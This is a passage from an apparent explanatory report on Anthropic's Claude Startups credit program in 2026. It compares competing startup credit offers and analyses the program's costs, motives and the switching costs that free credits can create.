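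Anthropic was still offering higher rate limits to venture-backed startups in May, but the November page doesn't mention rate limits, and the October reports don't list them as a benefit. A startup expecting a busy launch should ask which limits apply to it rather than assume that membership raises them.

### Has a new cohort opened?

Applications were still closed in November. Anthropic had not given a date for the next cohort and was telling founders to subscribe to its startup newsletter for news of it. *Claude Startups (Anthropic Startup Program)* (2026), an entry in an online directory of startup programs, had reported the same on 30 October.

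The directory entry also warns that other websites still repeat funding and company-age rules that Anthropic's page no longer contains. The five-year and two-year limits were real in October, when Ghose was publicizing them, but the next cohort may have different rules.

A founder who missed the October cohort can prepare for the next one by setting up a Console account and a company email address and writing a product description. In the meantime, they can use credits from other companies to pay for Claude. If the next cohort is also limited and Anthropic again admits companies on a rolling basis, applying on the first day could matter more than anything in the application.

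## How does the offer compare with other credits for startups?

For a startup without outside investors, the October offer was one of the better ones available. Its $1,000 in credits was typical for such a company, but it also included free Team seats. Startups with certain backers could get much more. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were each offering $500,000 in credits to every startup in the accelerator Y Combinator.

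### The main programs

This table compares the standard programs as of autumn 2026, leaving out special deals such as the one for Y Combinator. A Series B is usually a startup's third big round of share sales, after a seed round and a Series A.

| Program | Most a startup can get | Who qualifies | How long credits last | Equity asked for | Can credits pay for Claude? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Startups | $1,000, plus up to $100,000 through a partner VC | In October: under five years old, or funded in the past two. Now closed | Six months for the $1,000 | No | Yes, on the first-party API only |
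| OpenAI | Not published | Startups with a partner VC | Not published | No | No |
| Google for Startups | $350,000 for AI startups, $200,000 for others | Young startups that have venture funding or plan to seek it | Up to two years for AI startups | No | Not the main credits, but some members can get a separate $10,000 |
| Microsoft for Startups | $150,000 | Startups building software | 90 days for the first $5,000 | No | No |
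| AWS Activate | $200,000 with an investor or accelerator, $1,000 to start without | Founded in the past ten years, before Series B | Varies, shown in the startup's account | No | Yes, on Bedrock |
| NVIDIA Inception | Not published | Incorporated, under ten years old, with a use for NVIDIA's technology | Not published | No | Unclear |

The NVIDIA row is the least certain. It and the Google entries on duration and on Claude rely on *Claude startup credits while the cohort is full* (2026), an online comparison of credit programs. That comparison is wrong about OpenAI, so founders should check these entries with NVIDIA or Google.

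In June, *Apply for Activate Credits* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered up to $100,000 in credits to startups with a code from an investor or accelerator. By July, AWS was advertising a maximum of $200,000.

Microsoft has described its program in two ways. In one, any startup can get up to $5,000 in credits, to use within 90 days of signing up, and only companies with a referral code from an investor can get more. In September, Microsoft instead described a single program that every startup joins the same way, getting more credits as it uses more of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The September version is probably current, so the 90-day limit may be out of date.

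Google reserves its $350,000 offer for companies that use, or plan to use, its Gemini models as a foundation of their main product, according to Google Cloud's *Our AI program is built to accelerate AI Startups*. The customer-service company from the earlier sections, which runs on Claude, would have to plan to switch to Gemini to qualify. Google Cloud offers other startups up to $200,000.

The second year of Google's AI offer also seems to require spending. According to the comparison, Google gives up to $250,000 in the first year and "20% up to an additional $100,000" in the second. If that means 20% of the startup's bill, a company would need $500,000 of charges in the second year to get the full $100,000, and would pay the other $400,000 itself.

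Most startups get far less than these maximums. AWS reports giving over $8 billion in credits to the more than 350,000 startups that have joined Activate since 2013. That is an average of about $23,000 each, roughly a ninth of the current maximum. The average covers 13 years of changing offers, though, and some startups may have joined without getting any credits.

### Which credits can pay for Claude?

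Anthropic's credits work only on its own API, so a startup that uses Claude through a cloud provider needs that provider's credits. Whether those credits cover Claude depends on the provider's rules for third-party products.

Startups can spend AWS Activate credits on Claude as well as on servers and databases, which makes $1,000 from AWS more flexible than $1,000 from Anthropic. AWS sells Claude through AWS Marketplace, its store for other companies' products, and Activate credits don't normally cover Marketplace purchases. However, AWS (2026) makes an exception in its terms for other companies' AI models on Bedrock, and it names Anthropic as one of those companies on its application page.

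Using the credits this way can still fail. In *Has anyone with an AWS India (AISPL) account successfully subscribed to Anthropic*, a question on AWS's support forum, a founder with $1,000 in Activate credits reports being unable to subscribe to Claude on Bedrock because the Marketplace rejected the payment method, even though the founder had added a valid debit card. This is one case, involving an account with AWS's Indian company, but it is a good reason to test a small request before planning a launch around the credits.

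Microsoft's startup credits cover OpenAI's models on Azure but not Claude. Microsoft's *Use Azure credits* says the credits cover models that Azure sells directly, and lists Anthropic among the companies whose models they don't cover. A startup can still run Claude through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, but it gets a separate bill, even if it has unused Azure credits.

According to the comparison, Google also excludes Claude from its main credits because it bills other companies' models separately. The $10,000 exception is only for startups in its Scale tier, which requires venture funding, and they have to request it from their Google account executive. At 6 cents a question, it would pay for about 167,000 questions, ten times as many as Anthropic's $1,000.

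A startup can combine programs. If the customer-service company had $1,000 from Anthropic and $1,000 from AWS, it could answer about 33,000 questions, assuming that Claude costs the same on Bedrock. It should normally start with the credit that expires sooner. Using both takes some extra work, because the company's software has to switch between sending requests to Anthropic and to Bedrock.

### Does OpenAI still give startups credits?

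OpenAI still gives credits to startups, mostly through their investors. The comparison lists its program as discontinued, but in October 2026 OpenAI was inviting founders to "Unlock credits and dedicated support through eligible VC partners". It also has an application form for venture capital firms that want API credits and higher usage tiers for their portfolio companies.

OpenAI doesn't publish an amount for its startup credits, and not every founder can apply for them. Its arrangement is similar to Anthropic's in 2025, when founders needed a link from a partner VC.

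The amount of OpenAI credit a startup can get varies a lot between investors, as it does with Anthropic's partners. Balderton, a European venture capital firm, lists up to $50,000 for its companies, along with OpenAI's highest rate limits. Kalaari, an Indian firm, lists $7,500 for companies founded in the past seven years that have not raised a Series C round. A company that has already had OpenAI credits gets only the difference, so one that received $5,000 earlier could get another $2,500. Kalaari's listing may be older than Balderton's, as it gives GPT-4 as an example of OpenAI's models.

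OpenAI also runs a program in Australia. In March 2026, Dynamic Business reported that eligible startups there would get ten free seats on ChatGPT Business, with access to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. That is twice as many seats as Anthropic offered in October, though the two products have different prices and limits. By March, OpenAI had given Australian startups more than A$1.6 million in API credits. Gupta (2026) reported in *Two Sydney teenagers are building AI startups before they finish school* that the total was more than A$5.5 million by late August. OpenAI therefore gave out more than two-thirds of the total in about five months, which strongly suggests that the program had not been discontinued.

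### The contest for Y Combinator startups

Y Combinator invests in groups of startups and helps them develop over a few months. Airbnb and the payments company Stripe both went through it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI competed to give Y Combinator startups credits.

OpenAI made the first public move in May, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, used a Y Combinator event to offer every startup in the current group $2 million of OpenAI tokens in exchange for equity. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman makes ‘mic drop’ offer to every Y Combinator startup* (2026) puts the group at about 169 startups, so the whole offer would be worth about $338 million at OpenAI's prices.

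Startups could not know how much of their company they were giving up. The deal was an "uncapped SAFE", an agreement in which the investor pays now and gets shares later, at a price that depends on the company's valuation in its next priced funding round. OpenAI's $2 million would become roughly 10% of a company valued at $20 million, but 2% of one valued at $100 million.

That could be expensive for a startup that mainly needs cash. Inc. Russia, the Russian edition of the business magazine Inc., points out that startups can't pay employees, lawyers or rent with tokens, and that Y Combinator already takes 7% of each company. A team that used up its tokens before it had a working product would still have given up the shares. The investor Jason Calacanis also warned that OpenAI could learn about a startup's product from how it used the tokens and then copy the idea, though he did not claim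 that OpenAI had done this.

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had raised its offer to Y Combinator startups from $30,000 to $500,000 in free credits, with no equity in return. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic are giving away millions in computing power*, which summarizes the Journal's report, describes the increase as a counter to OpenAI's offer. But a fuller account in Chinese, 凤凰网科技's *美AI巨头为抢客户大打价格战* (2026), cites an Anthropic spokesperson who said the increase came "around the same time" as Altman's announcement. Anthropic may have been responding to OpenAI or may already have been planning the increase.

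OpenAI then changed its terms within weeks of the first offer. It kept the total at $2 million, but gave each startup $500,000 in credits without asking for equity and offered the other $1.5 million in exchange for shares. A company later valued at $20 million would give up about 7.5% of its shares for the optional part.

OpenAI's original offer required founders to give up equity for any tokens. By July, they could get $500,000 in credits from OpenAI and another $500,000 from Anthropic without giving up equity. Touchmark, an AI startup that Y Combinator accepted in May, had $1 million in credits from the two companies before the summer program formally began.

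ThePrint reported in 2024 that Amazon was already offering $500,000 in credits for Y Combinator's latest group of startups, to spend on AI models and Amazon's own chips.

### Where the $800 million estimate comes from

Anthropic and OpenAI could together offer Y Combinator startups up to $800 million in credits over a year, according to the accounts of the Journal's report. The calculation is simple:

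- Y Combinator runs four groups a year with about 200 startups each, or 800 startups.
- At $500,000 per startup, each AI company would offer $400 million.
- The two companies together would offer $800 million.

The estimate assumes that every startup takes both offers. If each of the four groups had 169 startups, the number TechCrunch gives for the spring, the total would fall to $676 million. The estimate also leaves out OpenAI's optional credits, which would add $1.2 billion if all 800 startups took them, though OpenAI would get shares in return.

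The $800 million is also a face value, as Inc. Russia notes, and the credits may cost the two companies much less to provide. AI companies can charge very different prices for the same use. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that someone paying $200 a month for Claude Max, a subscription for individuals, could use as much as $8,000 worth of tokens at API prices, and that the equivalent OpenAI subscription allowed up to $14,000. These are maximums for the heaviest users, and they don't measure what the tokens cost to produce. But they are a reason not to assume that $500,000 of credit costs the provider that much.

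Many startups would also struggle to use $500,000 in credit. At 6 cents a question, it pays for 8.3 million questions, enough to run the customer-service assistant for almost 23 years at a thousand questions a day. Coding agents use credit faster, but at the earlier estimate of $4.80 a task with caching, a startup would have to run about 285 tasks a day to use it all in a year.

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have wanted startups to use the credits heavily. Representatives of both companies advised founders on making the most of their tokens at the opening event of Y Combinator's summer program. One suggestion was "loop engineering", in which an AI agent repeats a task until it reaches a set goal. Ilia Bolgov, a co-founder of Touchmark, said the credits gave his company plenty of time to use as many tokens as possible, and that it was hard to imagine staying productive without them.

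### What else the Wall Street Journal found

The Journal found that some startups had received competing offers totaling more than $3 million in credits for cloud computing and AI tokens. That is about the size of the median seed round in the United States, according to the data company PitchBook.

Some later accounts, including The Decoder's, attribute the $3 million figure to one founder, Hans Ibarra of the AI voice startup Dialogus. OODA Loop's *AI Giants Are Handing Out Tons of Free Computing Power* reproduces the opening of the Journal's report, which uses Ibarra as an example of a founder receiving discounts but attributes the $3 million to "founders" in general. It is therefore unclear how much Ibarra was offered.

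Credits worth $3 million are less useful than a seed round of that size because a startup can spend each credit only with the company that gave it. A startup with $1 million in credits from each of three companies might use all of one offer and little of the others.

Credits can still reduce how much money a startup needs to raise. Ibarra said the credits a founder can get directly affect how far a product can scale, and that founders without them have to raise money to buy the same computing. Some early-stage founders told the Journal they could wait longer than expected to raise money. Others used one company's offer to get a better one from another.

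Google Cloud and Cursor were also competing with Anthropic and OpenAI for startups. Google Cloud was offering some startups up to $500,000, which is $150,000 more than its published maximum, and early access to Gemini models. It sometimes added time with engineers from Google DeepMind, its AI research lab. Cursor, which SpaceX had bought, offered a 75% discount until 5 July. In *Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are funding startups with AI credits*, Singh compares these offers with the free cloud credits that Amazon, Microsoft and Google gave startups in the previous decade to win them as customers.

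Christopher Acker, a co-founder of SuperPenguin, which helps companies track their AI spending, said that free credits would "always" decide which model to choose. Acker would take an expensive Anthropic model that was free with credits over a cheap Chinese model that cost money.

### Small grants for many startups, large grants for a few

Anthropic gave startups a $1,000 credit in October, a few months after offering Y Combinator companies $500,000 each. Offering that amount to 800 Y Combinator startups in a year would total $400 million, enough to give 400,000 startups the $1,000 credit or about 57,000 the full $7,000 package.

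The large grants go to companies that someone else has already chosen. Y Combinator picks its startups from many applicants and invests in them, so Anthropic can give each one a large credit without having to judge it from a short form. In October, Anthropic was offering credits to companies it knew little about, some of which might never have launched a product. These credits were small and expired after six months, which limited how much Anthropic could lose on each company.

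AWS makes a similar distinction, offering $1,000 to self-funded startups and up to $200,000 to those with a recognized backer. According to the comparison, self-funded startups can eventually get up to $5,000 from AWS. Microsoft's open offer also starts with $1,000, and startups get the rest of the first $5,000 after Microsoft verifies their business.

This makes Anthropic's October credit look normal for a company without investors, but the free seats were unusual. A $1,000 credit from either Anthropic or AWS would have been more than enough for the two founders who were still testing their assistant. Anthropic would also have given them two free Premium seats, and AWS's standard offer has no equivalent.

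AWS may have been the better choice for a startup that already had Claude Team, and so got no free seats, because AWS credit could pay for Claude or for running the rest of the product. AWS also kept accepting applications after Anthropic had stopped.

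## Why does Anthropic give credits to startups?

Anthropic says it gives startups credits because most people will get the benefits of AI through companies that build on the models, not only from the models directly. Infobae quotes this from Anthropic's October statement, in Spanish. Wprost reports that Anthropic also considers its work with founders and developers key to its mission.

The customer-service company from the earlier sections is an example of what Anthropic means. Someone who wants a refund types a question into the company's app and gets an answer, perhaps without having heard of Anthropic. Anthropic can't build an app like that for every kind of business, so it needs other companies to do it. TechRadar reports that Anthropic also expects startups to bring faster scientific discoveries and new kinds of products.

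Beth Robertson, who is responsible for startups at Anthropic, gave CNBC a more practical reason. According to Income Magazine, Robertson said startups are often the first to push Claude to its limits, and that they adopt new models quickly and use them for projects that had seemed impossible.

Customers like that are useful to Anthropic even before they pay. A large bank might spend months approving a new model, while a five-person startup can put it into its product and find out where it fails within a day. Robertson didn't call startups testers in that remark, but Anthropic's staff would hear about such failures in the program's group sessions.

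### Customers before a stock market listing

The press mostly gave a commercial explanation. Boursorama and Income Magazine both reported that Anthropic wanted the next generation of companies to build on its products, and linked this to its coming initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Capital's *Anthropic extinde Claude Startups* described the expansion as part of Anthropic's strategy before the IPO. According to Singh's account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, AI companies accept the upfront cost of credits hoping that startups will keep using their models once the credits run out.

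Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq under the ticker ANT on 19 November 2026, six weeks after the expansion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic had priced them at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to WBUR's *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq* (2026).

The link to the IPO is the weaker part of the commercial explanation. The last quarter that Anthropic reported before listing ended on 30 September, a week before the expansion, so new members could not have improved those results. A startup that joined in October also got a free year of Claude Team, so it would not pay for those seats until October 2027. At most, the program gave investors a reason to expect growth later.

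It is much more plausible that Anthropic wants future customers, and this is compatible with the stated reason. If the customer-service company succeeds, more people benefit from Claude and Anthropic earns more from the company's requests. The two aims conflict only if a startup would help many people but never pay much, or the reverse.

Some of the program's conditions look commercial. Startups could get free seats only if they were new to Team, and they could spend credits only on Anthropic's API. Neither condition helps the public get more out of AI. Letting in companies without investors fits Anthropic's stated reason better, though those companies can also become good customers.

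Research groups seem less likely than startups to multiply their spending on Claude, yet Anthropic plans to extend its August offer to scientists well beyond the first 10,000 seats. It evidently gives Claude away for reasons besides future sales. But only startups, which have more room to become large customers, got Premium seats for free.

Anthropic's legal form doesn't explain why it gives startups credits either. It is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, here developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes this duty on its cover. The duty is broad enough that Anthropic could meet it with or without giving startups credits.

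### How Anthropic makes its money

The financial figures in the prospectus help explain why a small customer might be worth paying for. Reuters saw a confidential version in September and reported the 2025 breakdown in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Customers who pay by usage brought in about $3.8 billion of nearly $4.6 billion in revenue, and subscriptions $789 million. Anthropic expects usage to supply "the substantial majority" of its revenue for the foreseeable future.

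With usage-based pricing, a startup's bill can grow as it finds more users, without anyone at Anthropic making another sale. If the customer-service company goes from 100 questions a day to 5,000, its monthly bill at 6 cents a question rises from $180 to $9,000.

Existing customers have been spending much more. Anthropic's "net revenue retention" was about 900% in September 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spent about $900, including those who had cut back or left. At that rate, a startup paying $200 a month would pay $1,800 a month a year later.

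The 900% figure is a poor guide to what to expect from a typical member of Claude Startups. It covers all of Anthropic's customers together, so those with the largest bills influence it most. It also comes from an exceptional year, in which Anthropic's total revenue rose roughly twelvefold.

The number of large customers grew just as fast. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from more than 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The customer-service company would reach $100,000 a year at about 4,600 questions a day.

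More than half of those large customers used both the Claude Platform, which developers build on, and at least one of Anthropic's own apps, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. The October offer introduced startups to both kinds of product by including API credit and Team seats. Anthropic hasn't connected the offer to this trend, but a company that wanted more customers to use both would make a similar offer.

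Anthropic also has reason to want a wider range of customers. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that the top five supplied roughly 25% in the first nine months of 2026. Many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time.

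Ordinary startups can't do much to reduce Anthropic's dependence on a few companies. A quarter of the $33.24 billion that Anthropic earned in those nine months is about $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion for each of the five. Replacing just one of them would take more than 90,000 startups paying $2,000 a month. Credits can make Anthropic less dependent on these companies only through the rare startup that becomes enormous, and nobody can reliably identify that startup from a two-minute application form.

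Anthropic is less generous to companies that already depend on it. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic takes a hard line on discounts once large customers have used up the tokens they bought. Treating startups more generously makes sense if the credits are meant to win business.

### The cloud companies' share

When a customer buys Claude through a cloud platform, Anthropic shares the revenue with the platform. Amazon and Google handled about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's sales in 2025, 47% of the total. Anthropic paid them roughly $351 million in fees, which Reuters calculated as an average of about 16 cents per dollar of those sales. The rate may differ between contracts.

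If a startup spends $2,000 a month on Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic would pay about $320 a month in fees, or $3,840 a year. Anthropic would keep that money if the startup bought from it directly.

Credits that work only on the first-party API therefore favor the more profitable route. A startup that spends its free $1,000 there has to open a Console account and write its software to send requests to Anthropic. When the credit runs out, the easiest next step is to add a payment card to the same account.

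This reason for the restriction is an inference, since Anthropic's program page states the restriction without explaining it. A simpler possible reason is that Amazon bills customers on Bedrock, so Anthropic would need Amazon's cooperation to take its own credits off those bills, and might owe Amazon a fee on usage it was giving away.

Selling directly may have advantages for Anthropic besides money. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes how Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. They can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. When a startup buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic gets a customer relationship that doesn't run through a competitor.

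Still, Anthropic describes the cloud platforms in its prospectus as a way to reach customers faster than any single company could by itself. Many large businesses already have contracts with Amazon or Google and would rather add Claude to an existing bill than approve a new supplier. A three-person startup has no purchasing department, so Anthropic gives up less by dealing with it directly.

### How many startups have to stay?

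Anthropic hasn't published how many startups keep paying after their free credits end. It is possible, though, to work out how many would have to stay for the October offer to pay for itself. The inputs below are assumptions, apart from the $7,000 value of the offer:

- A member uses 60% of the $7,000, or $4,200 of Claude at regular prices.
- Serving that usage costs Anthropic half the regular price, so the gift costs it $2,100.
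- A startup that stays pays $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year.
- Half of that is left after the cost of serving the startup, so it contributes $12,000 a year.

Dividing $2,100 by $12,000 gives 17.5%, so Anthropic would break even if 35 of every 200 members stayed for a year and the rest never paid anything. If the paying members stayed for two years, it would need only half as many.

Anthropic's real margins seem to be better than 50%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing costs. The first figure excludes partner fees because Anthropic counts them under "sales, marketing, and partnerships."

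The table shows how the answer changes with different assumptions. Where it uses the filing's margins, the cost of serving customers is assumed to be 15% of the regular price. This is approximate, because the filing's 85% margin is an average over all of Anthropic's products and includes customers who pay less than the regular price.

| Assumptions | Cost of the gift | Yearly contribution from a startup that stays | Share that must stay for a year |
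|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $2,100 | $12,000 | 17.5% |
| The same, but a startup pays $500 a month | $2,100 | $3,000 | 70% |
| 85% margin | $630 | $20,400 | 3% |
| 85% margin on the gift, 66% on later sales | $630 | $15,840 | 4% |
| 85% margin, heavy use of the free seats | $4,650 | $20,400 | 23% |
| 50% margin, heavy use of the free seats | $15,500 | $12,000 | More than 100% |

How much a startup goes on to pay matters a great deal. To spend $2,000 a month without caching, the customer-service company would have to handle about 1,100 questions a day, which is a lot for a young business. If members paid $500 a month, 70 of every 100 would have to stay, which seems unlikely for a program that accepted companies still building their first product.

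The free seats are the other big uncertainty, because their price is a poor guide to what they cost Anthropic. The rows with heavy use assume that each of the five seats uses $500 of Claude a month at API prices, five times the price of a Premium seat, and that the startup also spends its whole $1,000 credit. That isn't extreme compared with a SemiAnalysis estimate, reported by Inc. Russia, that the heaviest Claude Max users get 40 times their subscription price in usage. However, Team seats have their own limits, and many employees will use far less than those limits allow.

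At the filing's margins, Anthropic could break even on heavy users if about a quarter of them stayed. At a 50% margin, it would lose money on them in the first year even if they all stayed. But a startup whose engineers use Claude Code all day is probably also among the most likely to keep paying, so the members who cost Anthropic the most may also be the most valuable.

An average also doesn't show how unequal the results would be. If one member grew to spend $100,000 a year, it would contribute $85,000 at an 85% margin, enough to pay for about 135 gifts at $630 each. Under the first example's assumptions, including a 50% margin, it would still pay for almost 24 gifts. Like a venture capital fund, Anthropic could profit from the program even if most members disappeared, as long as a few grew very large.

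Anthropic could gain from giving credits to a startup that was always going to use Claude, provided the credits persuaded it to buy directly from Anthropic. Cloud platforms charge a fee on sales of Claude, so a startup that stays with the first-party API instead of buying $24,000 of Claude a year through a cloud platform saves Anthropic about $3,840. That is more than the whole cost of the gift in the first example.

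### Reasons not to give credits away

Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could serve. If a startup's free requests take capacity from a paying customer, Anthropic loses the full price that customer would have paid. The $4,200 of free use in the first example would then cost Anthropic $4,200 instead of $2,100, and 35% of members would have to stay instead of 17.5%.

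Anthropic can also rent more computing power at short notice, but at a higher price. In the third quarter of 2026, it took on $5 billion of short-term capacity, which was significantly more expensive than capacity under its long-term contracts, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. This was a main reason for its operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. Margins from the first half of the year may therefore be too optimistic for credits that startups spend in the winter.

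The October credits are small by comparison. If 10,000 startups each used 60% of the $7,000, they would use $42 million of Claude at regular prices, about as much as Anthropic earned every five and a half hours in the third quarter. If each startup cost Anthropic $2,100, the total cost would be $21 million. Tom's Hardware estimates that all free access to Claude cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of 2026. News accounts of the prospectus don't give a separate figure for startup credits, and an amount this small would be barely noticeable. Scarcity is therefore a better reason to limit membership than to have no program.

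The shortage may also ease around the time this year's startups begin to need more computing. Anthropic has signed purchase and lease agreements worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, with about $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030, according to CNN Chile. It has to pay for much of this capacity whether or not customers use it. Anthropic has warned that its margins may shrink if new hardware arrives before the revenue to support it, according to Tom's Hardware. A startup that begins with $1,000 of free credit in 2026 and grows for three years would help use that capacity.

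Investors pay close attention to margins, which makes free products harder to justify. The Decoder points out that AI companies were giving away credits just when they needed better margins for their planned IPOs. Anthropic's growth has also slowed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose 47% over the third quarter after more than doubling in the second.

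How much this should worry Anthropic is debatable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi considers the company profitable for the purposes that matter most, and notes that it still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Anthropic can clearly afford the October offer. The credits for Y Combinator startups are a more serious expense, though at the margins reported in the filing, they too would cost Anthropic much less than their face value.

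A harder problem is that some members would have paid anyway. Suppose that in the first example, 10 of the 100 members would have bought the same $4,200 of Claude without the program. Anthropic would have had to serve them in any case, so each of their gifts costs it $4,200 in lost sales. The total cost for 100 members rises from $210,000 to $231,000. The program also didn't win those ten companies as customers, so about 19 others would have to stay for Anthropic to break even. In all, about 29 of the 100 would be paying a year later.

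Giving free seats only to companies new to Team limited this loss. In October, the published rules placed no similar restriction on the $1,000 credit, so a startup with a large API bill could use it to pay for requests it would have made anyway.

Anthropic could estimate how many customers it gains because of the program. It had far more applicants than places, so it could compare the later spending of startups that got in with the spending of similar startups still waiting when the places ran out. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic chose the members rather than selecting them at random, but it would be much better evidence than a count of members who go on to pay. Anthropic hasn't announced such a study.

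## Do free credits tie a startup to one supplier?

Free credits probably do little by themselves to tie a startup to Claude, since the startup can use them up and leave. But the work its engineers do in the meantime, such as tuning prompts and learning Claude Code, makes leaving harder. The free Team seats in the October offer may therefore do more to keep a startup than the $1,000 credit.

### Why sellers give discounts to new customers

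A switching cost is what a customer loses by moving to another supplier. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that it arises whenever a customer makes an investment in its current seller that it would have to repeat with a new one. For example, someone who has spent months learning one software package would have to learn another in order to switch.

Sellers therefore have a reason to compete for customers before those customers have invested anything. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), the standard survey of the subject, calls the usual result "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing, in which a low price attracts customers and a high one later exploits their difficulty in leaving.

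Suppose switching to another model would cost the customer-service company from the earlier sections $6,000. Once its assistant runs on Claude, Anthropic could charge it almost $6,000 more than a rival would without making it worthwhile to switch. If several suppliers foresee this and compete equally hard, each will offer up to $6,000 in free credits to win the company. The company then gets $6,000 at the start and pays it back later through higher prices, so it loses nothing overall. But if the best offer is $1,000, it ends up about $5,000 worse off.

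Y Combinator startups, which could get $500,000 each from Anthropic and OpenAI, look closer to the favorable case. Startups without investors received no offers that large.

Farrell and Klemperer think that competition for new customers often fails to make up for what customers pay later, and that switching costs are more likely to raise prices than lower them, partly because sellers concentrate on their existing customers instead of trying to win their rivals'. The low starting price also leads buyers to make bad choices. A startup that designs its assistant while tokens are free has little reason to cache its instructions, and may discover only when the credit runs out that each question costs 6 cents instead of the 3 it would cost with caching.

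This is better supported by theory than by data. Klemperer wrote in 2005 that there was little convincing empirical evidence on whether switching costs raise profits, although a few laboratory experiments suggested that they do.

Anthropic's pricing gives small customers some protection. It publishes one price per token, so raising that price to exploit startups that couldn't easily leave would also put off new customers. Anthropic cut the price with Opus 5.5. Credits weaken this protection somewhat, because they make Claude cheaper only for the startups that receive them. The protection also weakens if a startup grows large enough to negotiate its own contract, since Anthropic could then set a separate price for it.

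### What would a startup have to move?

A plain API call is the easiest part to move to another supplier. The assistant sends text to Claude and gets text back, and rival models work in much the same way. A developer has to change the address, the access key and the request format, which might take an afternoon. The company's customer records can stay in its own database.

Prompts, the instructions that tell the model how to behave, take longer to adapt for another model. The customer-service company may have spent months adjusting the wording until Claude stopped promising refunds that the policy didn't allow. Another model may respond differently to the same wording, so the company has to test that model.

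Suppose the company has saved 300 past questions with answers it approved. Sending them to a rival model at 6 cents each costs $18. Checking the new answers at two minutes each takes ten hours, and the team may need to rewrite the prompt and run the test twice more. At $75 an hour, the 30 hours of checking cost $2,250. If the rival is 20% cheaper than Claude, the company gets that money back at very different speeds depending on its size:

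| Questions a day | Monthly bill on Claude | Monthly saving | Time to recover $2,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $180 | $36 | More than five years |
| 1,000 | $1,800 | $360 | About six months |
| 5,000 | $9,000 | $1,800 | About five weeks |

A small startup may therefore stay with Claude even though it pays more, because it spends so little that the savings wouldn't justify moving. A larger company has more to gain from moving, but it usually has more prompts to rewrite too.

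The saved questions are useful with any supplier, and they make every later switch easier. A company without them might not find out that a new model was worse until its customers complained.

Agents are harder to move than the assistant because small differences between models add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, it finishes 37% of 100-step tasks. At 98%, it finishes 13%. Real agents can often notice and fix mistakes, so the difference would usually be smaller. But a startup that has adjusted its tools and error handling to Claude would need to test whole tasks on the new model, which takes much longer than reading 300 answers.

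Engineers' habits also make it harder to switch suppliers. The code they write with Claude Code stays with the company when the subscription ends, but switching means learning a different tool and rewriting any instructions they saved for Claude Code. They may also prefer the tool they know.

Employees who aren't engineers may have stored months of documents and conversations in Claude's Projects. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, expects that moving such material will become a real issue for companies within one to two years, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Charles Radclyffe, who runs the software company EA Global AI, advises customers who sign long contracts to secure the right to export their prompts, workflows and tests as well as their data.

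A startup can avoid much of the cost of switching suppliers by keeping the original documents, prompts and tests in its own systems from the start. This is much easier to do with five employees than after two years of growth.

### How often do companies switch?

Large companies often use several models, but they don't often switch suppliers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, and 37% reported using five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. In Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, 11% of respondents had switched suppliers in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier.

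Both findings can be true, because a company can add a second supplier for a new task and keep the old task with the first. The customer-service company might keep its assistant on Claude and use a cheaper model to sort incoming emails. It would then count as a user of several models, but moving the assistant off Claude would be no easier.

Many customers may have stayed because they were satisfied, so the low rate of switching doesn't prove that they felt trapped. Menlo Ventures also estimated that OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on model APIs fell from 50% to 25% between the end of 2023 and mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose to 32%. So the market leader could change quickly even though few customers switched in a given year, perhaps because much of the spending was new. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about its market share estimates.

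These 2025 surveys mostly cover established companies. A startup with $1,000 of credit and two engineers might use fewer models because it has less time to maintain them, or switch more often because it has built less.

No published study appears to have examined whether free credits change which supplier a startup keeps. Christopher Acker said credits would "always" decide which model to choose, but he was talking about the first choice, not what happens after the credits run out.

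### Can customers leave at any time?

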